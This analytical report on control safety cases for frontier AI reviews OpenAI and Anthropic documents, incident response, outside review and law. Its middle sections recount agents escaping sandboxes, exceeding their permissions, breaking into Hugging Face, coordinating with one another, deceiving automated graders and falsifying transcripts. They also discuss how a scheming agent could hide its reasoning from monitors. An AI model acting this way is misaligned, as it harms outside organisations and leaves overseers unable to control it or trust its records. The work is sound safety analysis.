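To support containment, developers should use saved versions of the model being trained to attack the sandboxes, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could touch. They should first analyse whether the attack is safe to run. They should also store records of agents' actions in a form nobody can alter. OpenAI recommends a live monitoring system that misses as little as possible, with an urgent alert that pages someone on call and automatically pauses the run before it causes harm.

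This proposal relies more on control than Anthropic's main claims do, because containment and monitoring don't depend on the model's intentions. But it is a list of good practices, and a developer could follow all of them and still not know how much risk remained. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the run.

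In November, OpenAI explained how its reliance on different protections changes as a model moves from research to internal use to customers. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during research, when it is least certain of a model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, in sandboxes and virtual machines on a cluster that is itself cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests containment against realistic abilities, as long as the attacking models do their best.

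The restrictions have to loosen when employees start using a model for practical work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that employees can give the model access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and system-level controls, along with live monitoring.

This arrangement is practical because a model with no access to anything can't do much useful work. It also means containment is tightest where the model has the fewest opportunities to do harm, and OpenAI relies more on alignment as those opportunities grow. Much of the evidence for that alignment comes from the research stage, where a scheming model has strong reason to behave well.

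### Whether any case rests on control alone

The table compares the main documents. Some describe how to build a case and some argue about a particular model.

| Document | Main premise | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's control sketch, 2024 | Even a hostile model can't do serious harm without getting caught | Hypothetical tests of the monitor in realistic simulations | Anthropic published it to get feedback |
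| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, 2025 | The model is unreliable at complex tasks, bad at concealment and unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals | Tests of capability and sabotage, an alignment audit, experience with earlier models, some monitoring | METR agreed that the risk was very low, with reservations about two claims |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | The model has no coherent dangerous goals and could not undermine the assessment of its alignment | Prior expectations, the alignment assessment, limits on complex tasks | METR reviewed two versions |
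| Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment | Background expectations, monitoring of training, tests of abilities such as keeping secrets | METR's review of the February risk report does not apply |
| OpenAI's training proposal, September 2026 | Alignment training, containment and monitoring together prevent harm during training | Checks on training data, attacks on the sandboxes, live monitoring | Senior managers inside the company, each with a veto |
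| OpenAI's account of its stages, November 2026 | Containment and monitoring matter most in research, alignment and system-level controls more in deployment | Evaluations of models and safeguards at each stage, continuous red-teaming | An internal safety review before each new stage |

Only the control sketch is designed to rely on control alone, and it describes a hypothetical deployment. Even there, the developer has to trust its monitors and find separate evidence about what the model could do if someone stole it. OpenAI's research stage comes closest in practice, but OpenAI still counts alignment training among its protections. The published Google DeepMind case that RobotCorp's team examined also depended on control, but not on control alone.

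The test proposed for the worked example, which is to assume that the model is scheming and check how much of the argument still holds, is also useful here. Quite a lot of the argument for Opus 4 still holds, because the model would still be bad at long tasks and at concealment, and Anthropic would still have some monitoring, although a leak would remain possible. Much less of the argument holds for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If either model is scheming, its alignment assessment was wrong, and the claim that the model couldn't undermine that assessment was probably wrong too, so the argument would depend mostly on monitoring and security. A rating of "very low" doesn't show how much of the reassurance comes from those safeguards and how much from trusting the model.

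## Revising or withdrawing the case after incidents and changes

A control safety case is valid only as long as its premises remain true. Suppose the company in the worked example had met its limit and deployed the agent, and an engineer then gave the agent a new tool. The company's estimate of 0.05% would apply only to the system as it was before the change. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still applies, and revoke the certification as soon as evidence invalidates the case. They think this is especially important for AI, because users may find new ways to make a model misbehave and the model may learn something dangerous while it is in use.

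### Events that should reopen the case

The company should decide in advance which events require it to reopen the safety case, because once it depends on the agent, it will be tempted to treat each event as minor.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | What the company has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the agent | Every measurement made on the old version | Red-team tests, catch rate and margin of safety |
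| A new tool, or memory between sessions | What the agent can do inside its limits | Tests against the monitor and reviewers, with the tool or memory switched on |
| Wider permissions, even for one team | The list of routes to harm | Containment tests and a search for new routes |
| A less sensitive monitor | The catch rate | Planted attacks at the new setting |
| A missed attack, or an alert nobody acted on | Recognition or response | A search for other misses, then an unannounced drill |
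| An ability that the tests did not predict | The margin of safety | Elicitation and a new comparison with the red team |
| An incident at a developer with similar safeguards | Any premise the two companies share | A direct check of that premise |

The company can test a planned change before making it and keep the old arrangement running in the meantime. But after an attack is missed or the model shows an unexpected ability, a premise of the safety case may already be false, so the company should stop the agent, or remove the access in question, until it has checked.

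OpenAI was right not to wait for certainty about Astra's hacking abilities. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to all use of Astra with tools after deciding that the model might have reached the Critical level. Waiting for confirmation would have meant more than three weeks of weaker checks.

A long task may need reassessment before it ends. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made at the start of a test. He argues that each time an agent acquires a new capability, the company should reassess the agent's tools and whether the task should continue. A company can't repeat a red-team exercise mid-session, so it would need automatic rules, such as ending any session in which the agent obtains access that its task did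 not include.

### Drift without a single event

Safeguards can also weaken without any event that would reopen the case. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen at a company whose staff use a coding agent. Permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Nobody updates the agent's instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision may be reasonable, but productivity pressure, alert fatigue and growing trust in the agent influence all of them, so the safeguards weaken together.

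In the worked example, suppose the monitor's miss rate drifts from 1% to 2% and the reviewers' from 5% to 10%. Together these changes raise the risk over 90 days from 0.05% to about 0.2%, twice the limit, though neither looks alarming alone.

The company might not notice from its tests that its monitor has started missing more attacks. Suppose it plants 300 attacks a month and reopens the safety case if the monitor misses six or more. If the miss rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the company has only about a 56% chance of reopening the case that month. It also has about an 8% chance of reopening the case in a month when the miss rate is still 1%.

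It should therefore also track conditions that tend to weaken safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the coverage of monitoring, the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of permission exceptions. The safety case could set a limit for each.

Someone also has to be responsible for these limits. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents described the systems that enforce rules on access and sandboxing, but not who keeps those rules up to date. Reviewers who check one code change at a time won't notice that the rules have become too loose overall. The public documents also didn't name anyone with the authority to pause a model, so an outsider couldn't tell who would notice the rules loosening or who could act on it.

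This analysis shows how drift could happen but doesn't show that it does. OpenAI's experience gives the idea some support. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough.

### Which premises failed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI's account of the incident shows which premises the company had relied on, although it is not a safety case.

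The first was isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents could still reach a shared internal service, which they needed for ordinary work, and found previously unknown flaws in it.

OpenAI also expected most agents to work alone, but agents on unrelated tasks left messages for one another, shared what they found and divided up the work. A safety case that assessed each session separately would have missed this danger, which is why Clymer and colleagues include a step for harm that several subsystems cause together.

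Coverage failed because OpenAI had concentrated its misalignment monitoring on internal coding and did not run it on these tests. But other people and tools did notice the agents, and the response to those warnings failed too:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
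- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They closed the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. By early on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

The June alert came two weeks before the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face on 11 July. A tool had flagged the activity as suspicious, but nobody stopped the test, so better detection would not have fixed the problem.

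Each of these events should have reopened the case. In July, OpenAI fixed specific flaws but did not act on the broader evidence that its agents could find such flaws. The leaders handling the response did not know that agents were coordinating, or did not see why it mattered.

The final response was also slow. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after an alert, and in the meantime agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

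OpenAI has since changed its safeguards for each premise. Besides the stricter network controls and wider monitoring described earlier, its August plan called for running high-risk code in virtual machines and restricting shared services more tightly. To improve its response, OpenAI planned to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop activity or approve a restart. It was also working on a way to end tests automatically if on-call staff did not respond.

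OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A control argument can't rely on any part of that reduction that depends on the model choosing to follow instructions.

### September, and Anthropic's disclosures

Isolation failed again on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家. This time the monitors were running and staff responded within minutes, so isolation was the only premise that failed. But it failed after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening it, so a developer should be cautious about relying on isolation alone.

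In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a different premise failed, namely that the test environment would keep the models away from real organisations. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. eWeek adds that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. A developer has to justify its assumptions about a test environment before it collects evidence there, because a test of dangerous abilities can itself cause harm.

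### What OpenAI's replay shows

OpenAI tested its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that in this test the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

These figures depend on what counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' first outside internet access after the repair came just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face. The lead of just over 30 hours suggests that OpenAI counted from a later event, perhaps when agents broke out of the sandbox itself on 9 July. A safety case should specify which event it counts from, because a monitor that responds only to the second or third breach leaves less time to act.

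The replay is still useful, because if the new monitors had missed a known attack, nobody should have trusted them to catch an unfamiliar one. The company in the worked example should replay its past incidents after every change to its monitor, just as software engineers rerun tests for old faults. But passing a replay is much weaker evidence than catching a new attack.

One reason is that OpenAI, while investigating the incident, improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved. If the replay used the improved monitor, it was partly a test on the same case that had guided the improvements. Suppose a monitor improved this way would pass the replay 99% of the time if it were good at catching new attacks, and 95% of the time if it were not. Passing would then barely change the odds that it is good at catching them. If the corresponding figures for a new attack were 90%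 and 30%, catching that attack would triple the odds.

The recorded agents also can't react to the new monitors. In July they wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. An agent that knew about the monitor and wanted to avoid it might write down much less of its reasoning. The replay therefore measures how well the monitors catch agents that made little effort to hide from people, not how well they would catch an agent using its best strategy.

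The records may also be unreliable. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites METR's finding that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. OpenAI said that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately receive. METR may have examined different copies, so OpenAI should show that the records in the replay match what the agents did.

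Even a fresh test would provide little evidence if it covered only one incident. At the 95% confidence level used for red-team tests, one catch in one attempt is compatible with a catch rate as low as 5%. Hundreds of agents were active over several days in the July incident, so monitors had many chances to notice something. They might have only one chance to notice a single harmful change to a password system.

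The replay also does not show whether staff would stop the test after an alert, which they failed to do in June. Diario TI notes that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published.

The live breach the monitors caught in September is better evidence than the replay. A developer can also make its replays more informative by holding back some incident records and testing the monitor on them only after it has finished making changes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits and red-teaming alongside tests on recorded incidents. Outsiders could add tests that OpenAI did not design. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developer.

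### An alignment problem or neglected security

According to an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the AI safety community has largely seen these incidents as a crisis for alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners have largely blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions.

OpenAI's findings support the alignment reading. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part, but this did not protect Hugging Face, because the rest kept sharing what they had found. A model that usually behaves well may therefore be dangerous when many copies run at once.

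The security reading also has good evidence. The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, LangGuard AI's chief technology officer, who considered some of the sandboxed agents' access entirely unnecessary. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that, after earlier tests showed models could escape, OpenAI was warned that its training approach could lead to this kind of incident.

The essay mostly agrees with the security practitioners. It argues that either known control methods or existing norms of organisational governance would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It also argues that control is still an unsolved problem, because more capable agents will require better methods, usable tools and organisations that adopt them. It predicts that additional investment in control will help more than additional investment in alignment.

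The claim about known methods is persuasive for the July incident, because OpenAI could have limited the agents' access, monitored the tests or stopped them after the June alert. It is less clear that known methods can reliably prevent an escape. A configuration error broke OpenAI's isolation in September, although monitoring then limited the damage.

The two readings also overlap. In June, responders saw suspicious network activity and linked it to a hacking test, where some such activity is normal. To understand how serious it was, they also had to recognise that agents were pursuing goals outside their task. OpenAI now says that such incidents don't always fit its usual safety or security categories, and wants specialists in both to respond together.

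A third reading is that the incident refutes control altogether. Henry describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany said it had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry replies that monitoring was not running, so it could not have failed. His reply holds for misalignment monitoring, but not for containment, which OpenAI did try.

The security reading is more directly relevant to a control safety case because it identifies premises that were false. The alignment reading shows why a developer should assume the worst about an agent even without evidence of scheming. The July agents were mostly trying to pass a test, but they still acted much like adversaries.

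The essay says its own newsletter had been too confident that companies would take basic control precautions. A safety case should therefore include evidence that each safeguard is running wherever the argument relies on it, not just that the company has it.

### Pauses as withdrawal

OpenAI paused activities because it no longer trusted the safeguards around them. The pauses had a similar effect to withdrawing safety cases, though OpenAI did not describe them that way.

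| What OpenAI stopped | How long |
|---|---|
| The hacking test involved in July | Stopped from 19 July, fully blocked by 20 July and still disabled when OpenAI reported in August |
| The research model mainly responsible, and models derived from it | All training and use stopped by 25 July, apart from one copy found later |
| Frontier-model work in research clusters that could run code or use internet-capable tools | Paused after the incident; many workloads were still waiting in August |
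| Reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models after 20 September | 11 days |

Withdrawing a model completely is harder than switching off one service. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another copy that was receiving little traffic. Unless a developer has a list of every running copy before an incident, it can't be sure that a withdrawal is complete.

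A safety case also needs conditions for restarting. In early July, OpenAI let testing resume after repairing known flaws, and agents escaped again within about a day. In August it set a higher standard for its largest run. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment first. These are sensible requirements, but they don't specify what result would keep the run on hold. A safety case should set that result in advance, when the developer is under less pressure to restart.

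A developer can also return a model to use gradually. Forkast reports that after pausing the long-running model earlier in the year, OpenAI created new tests from the incident, retrained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI said the work after the July incident took substantial engineering effort and caused significant costs and delays to its research. It also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. In the worked example, the company would lose about 156,000 of its million planned sessions during a two-week pause. A manager facing that loss has a strong incentive to decide that a warning is not serious enough to reopen the case.

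The company can reduce this pressure by making withdrawal less disruptive. It could keep the previous version of the agent available, provided that version's safety case still holds and does not rely on the premise that failed. It could also bar the new agent from security-critical code but let it keep working elsewhere, as long as the incident has not cast doubt on the containment that enforces this restriction.

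## Who reviews the case and what the law requires

A company that loses money whenever it withdraws a safety case may be biased when judging whether the case still holds. The usual remedy is outside review, but experience in older industries shows that reviewers can approve a bad safety case because they check its contents without noticing what is missing.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that a recent safety case had missed the danger, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

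In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the safety case went wrong. He said the Ministry of Defence paid the aircraft's manufacturer several hundred thousand pounds to write it. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although the manufacturer had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The manufacturer had also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel ran close to very hot pipes.

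Involving an outsider was not enough, since the project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. He cited a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An auditor could make the same mistake with the company in the worked example by confirming that the red team filed 2,995 reports and that the right managers signed them, without asking whether any of the attacks were good.

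Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were invaluable when used properly. He wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to have a major role in writing them. For a control case, those people include the engineers who use the agent and the staff who respond to its alerts. They are likely to know about permission exceptions and ignored alarms that a specialist writing team does not.

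### Leveson's objection

Safety engineer Nancy Leveson doubts safety cases as a method. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She worries that people who set out to prove something look for evidence that supports it. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarizes her criticisms as confirmation bias, assurance that comes only after the design is finished, and treating the safety case as paperwork.

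Confirmation bias could affect a control case without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the company needs a 99% catch rate. When the monitor raises a vague alert about a planted flaw, the team has to decide whether that counts as a catch, and will be tempted to say yes. The team may also stop looking for new attacks once the monitor reaches the target, but keep working on the monitor if it falls short.

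Reviewers may share the bias. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant reported Leveson as suggesting that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the authors' way of thinking instead of challenging it. Another participant, Peter Ladkin, asked why the people who approve designs in civil aviation don't have the same problem. Perhaps it is because they can check a design against detailed rules, whereas the reviewer of a safety case starts from an argument that its authors chose.

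Nancy Leveson also questions whether safety cases work. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes her claim that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In the same mailing-list thread, she pointed out that civil aviation relies on prescriptive rules and has one of the best safety records, and she asked advocates of safety cases for scientific evidence that their approach is better.

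Comparing whole industries can't settle this, because drilling for oil and flying aircraft differ in many other ways. Danger alone doesn't explain the difference in accident rates either. *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, expert testimony published by the MIT Energy Initiative, notes that flying at 30,000 feet and living in a nuclear submarine are also dangerous, yet both have very low accident rates. Leveson's alternative is hard to apply to AI control because nobody has decades of experience from which to write detailed rules. A regulator could require some basics now, such as monitoring every test of hacking ability, but it couldn't write a rule that guarantees a monitor will catch a scheming model.

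Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept part of her criticism. They reject the premise that developers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible concern. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid entirely. If so, telling authors to be objective will not be enough, and someone else has to argue against the safety case.

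### A case for the other side

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. A competent outside team would write it, arguing that the system is dangerous, and the evaluators would decide after hearing both sides. The researchers compare this to putting the AI on trial. They want several rounds of argument and some in-person discussion, as in the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. They also suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organisations so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

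In the worked example, the opposing team would try to show that the agent will get a harmful change into production. It might find a security-critical file missing from the company's list, or argue that the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws as the monitor, which would raise the risk from 0.05% towards 1%. The company would have to answer with evidence, and if it had none, the evaluators would use the higher figure.

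Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that these were meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. They are right that Clymer and colleagues borrowed the term without saying much about its history. But Haddon-Cave's "risk case" was a safety case written in-house and renamed to remind people that their task was to manage risk, not to assume safety. A decision against that idea is weak evidence about whether an independent opponent would help. The ministry did not dismiss his criticisms either. Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009) says the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and planned a new approach to safety cases.

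An opposing team can be biased too. If its reputation depends on finding faults, it may present a trivial fault as a serious one, and evaluators who can't tell the difference may side with whoever argues better. The evaluators therefore need enough technical skill to test the disputed claims themselves.

Hawkins would challenge the argument earlier. In his method, the people writing the safety case stop after adding each layer of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. He distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim. A planted flaw that reached production would rebut the claim that the safeguards stop such flaws. Learning that the reviewers knew about the test would undercut the claim, because the safeguards might still work but the test wouldn't show it. Independent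 reviewers then examine the case, possibly several times, while the company can still change the system easily.

Feakins and colleagues also want work on the case to start early in development and continue until the system is retired. They fear that a case written just before deployment will become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. This criticism applies to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which came out five months after the model, but applies less to OpenAI's proposal for safety cases during training.

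Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Clymer and colleagues about turning safety arguments into fixed standards. Clymer and colleagues favour this where possible, because clear requirements are more objective. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is valuable because its argument is fitted to the particular system. Both can be right about different parts of a control case. A regulator could require monitoring of every session with access to security-critical code, but someone will always have to judge whether the red team found the agent's best attack.

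### What an outside reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only the finished document can check its logic but not whether its factual claims are true. To judge a control case, the reviewer needs four kinds of access.

**Test records.** The company should give the reviewer the original record of every attack, including abandoned attempts and tests it decided not to count. A sample is not enough when the limit on the miss rate is strict. If the company wrongly recorded one missed attack among 2,995 as a catch, correcting the error would raise the upper bound on the miss rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A reviewer who rechecked 300 records at random would have a 10% chance of finding the error. The records should also come from a system the agent can't edit, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident.

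**Redacted passages.** Readers of the public version can't tell whether the company removed a password or an unfavorable result, so the reviewer has to read everything removed and say whether any of it weakens the conclusion.

The reviewer should be able to run new attacks against the monitor at the setting the company actually uses, and follow each alert until someone acts on it.

Reviewers should choose which staff to interview and speak to them without a manager present. The on-call engineer can describe what happens when an alert arrives during a busy night, which may differ from the written procedure.

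Reviews so far have been limited. METR could question Anthropic about the Opus 4 report but had little independent access to the company's staff. Neither METR nor Redwood Research had verified OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring.

Developers have since promised closer access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they could watch a safeguard change from week to week and talk to staff who haven't yet prepared an answer.

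That closeness could also make evaluators less independent. Someone who works beside the safety team for a year may come to share its assumptions, which is the problem Leveson saw with regulators. The company could also end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. To be useful for a control case, the agreement should let evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's approval and prevent the company from removing them because of what they find. Rotating the evaluators would help too, though each new group would need time to learn the systems.

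### Publishing evidence without helping the agent

The more a company publishes about its safeguards, the easier they are for outsiders to check. But the agent may be able to read the same report, or a later model may learn about it in training. A list of attacks that got past the monitor, for example, would help outsiders judge the monitor but could also help either model evade it.

The company can usually publish the structure of the argument, the number of attacks, the overall miss rate and the reviewers' opinion. A 1% miss rate, for example, doesn't reveal which attacks the monitor misses. The company should withhold the attacks that still work, the rules that trigger an alert and any predictable gaps in monitoring. Response times are harder to classify because they help outsiders judge whether an alert would come in time, but also show an agent how quickly it would have to act.

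Too much secrecy inside the company can also keep a safety case from the staff it depends on. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, notes that the Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal. If on-call staff can't read a control case, they may not know that it assumes they will stop the agent within half an hour. Each team should at least have the part of the case that depends on that team, stored on a system the agent can't reach.

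Outside reviewers' copies need the same protection. A full set of successful attacks would help anyone trying to misuse the agent, and would help the agent itself if a reviewer used the agent to summarise the records. Reviewers could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises, provided they can keep their own notes.

### What the law asks for

AI developers face weaker legal duties than operators of British nuclear sites. The conditions of every British nuclear site licence require the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review its safety cases periodically. Inspectors judge the substance of a safety case, though the regulator doesn't prescribe its format.

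| Law or code | Status in late 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Risk assessment under the developer's own framework, and disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | A written justification of the remaining risk, close to a safety case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Mainly disclosure |
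| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audits, which are not the same as a safety case |

SB 53 is especially relevant to control because it covers models that a developer uses only internally. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also follow that framework and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of this risk. But the developer can report in a summary that the risk is low without including the evidence a reviewer would need. The law also limits catastrophic risk to single incidents involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A harmful code change like the one in the worked example would usually fall well below that threshold.

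SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. That text gives investigators something to examine after an accident, but the law doesn't give independent reviewers access to it beforehand.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial methods, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Act doesn't require a safety case, but the Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show how they comply, comes much closer to doing so. Signatories agree to assess risks including loss of control, and to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the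 remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margins they allowed and what conditions would invalidate the explanation. They also agree to independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. A developer could use a good control case as a large part of this report. The main gap is internal use, because the Act's duties mainly cover models placed on the EU market.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their approach to safety and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Incident reports could help reviewers learn which premises fail in practice, as the Hugging Face incident did, but they don't show before deployment that the premises hold.

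The value of Illinois's audits will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a developer followed its own written framework, they could approve a developer that followed a weak one. Haddon-Cave criticised military audits for much the same reason. To test a control case properly, auditors would also have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and have the access to do so.

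A developer can therefore satisfy most of these rules without making a control argument that an opponent has tested. For now, whether anyone reviews such an argument properly depends mostly on the developer.

### Accepting, limiting or refusing a case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide lists faults that its inspectors have repeatedly found in safety cases. Authors state an unsupported assumption early on and later treat it as a fact. They postpone problems that they should have solved, or use an impressive calculation based on poor data to justify doing nothing. The guide tells inspectors to assume that a facility is unsafe until someone proves otherwise. A reviewer of a control case can do the same by asking six questions and accepting the case only if every answer is yes.

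| Question | Limit the deployment if | Refuse the case if |
|---|---|---|
| Has an independent team looked for missing routes to harm, and has the developer closed them? | Removing some of the agent's access would close the remaining routes | A serious route is still open |
| Does the written case match the system now running? | Only some teams or tools differ, and the developer can exclude them | The developer can't say which version or permissions the tests covered |
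| Does the risk meet the limit if the agent is scheming? | It does so only for less sensitive work | It does so only by counting evidence of alignment |
| Has the reviewer checked the records behind every claim that could change the conclusion? | The unchecked claims concern work the developer can exclude | The developer withholds records about containment or monitoring |
| Have unannounced drills shown that staff can stop the agent in time? | They can do so only during certain hours | They can't do so reliably at any hour |
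| Does the case name the events that would end it, and someone with authority to act on them? | The list is incomplete, but a much shorter deployment would avoid the missing events | Nobody outside the product team can stop the deployment |

The company in the worked example would fail the third question because its range of estimates extends well above the limit. A reviewer should reject its case for using the agent on security-critical code. The reviewer could still approve the agent for other work if the company showed that the agent can't reach the security-critical files and that a harmful change elsewhere would do much less damage.
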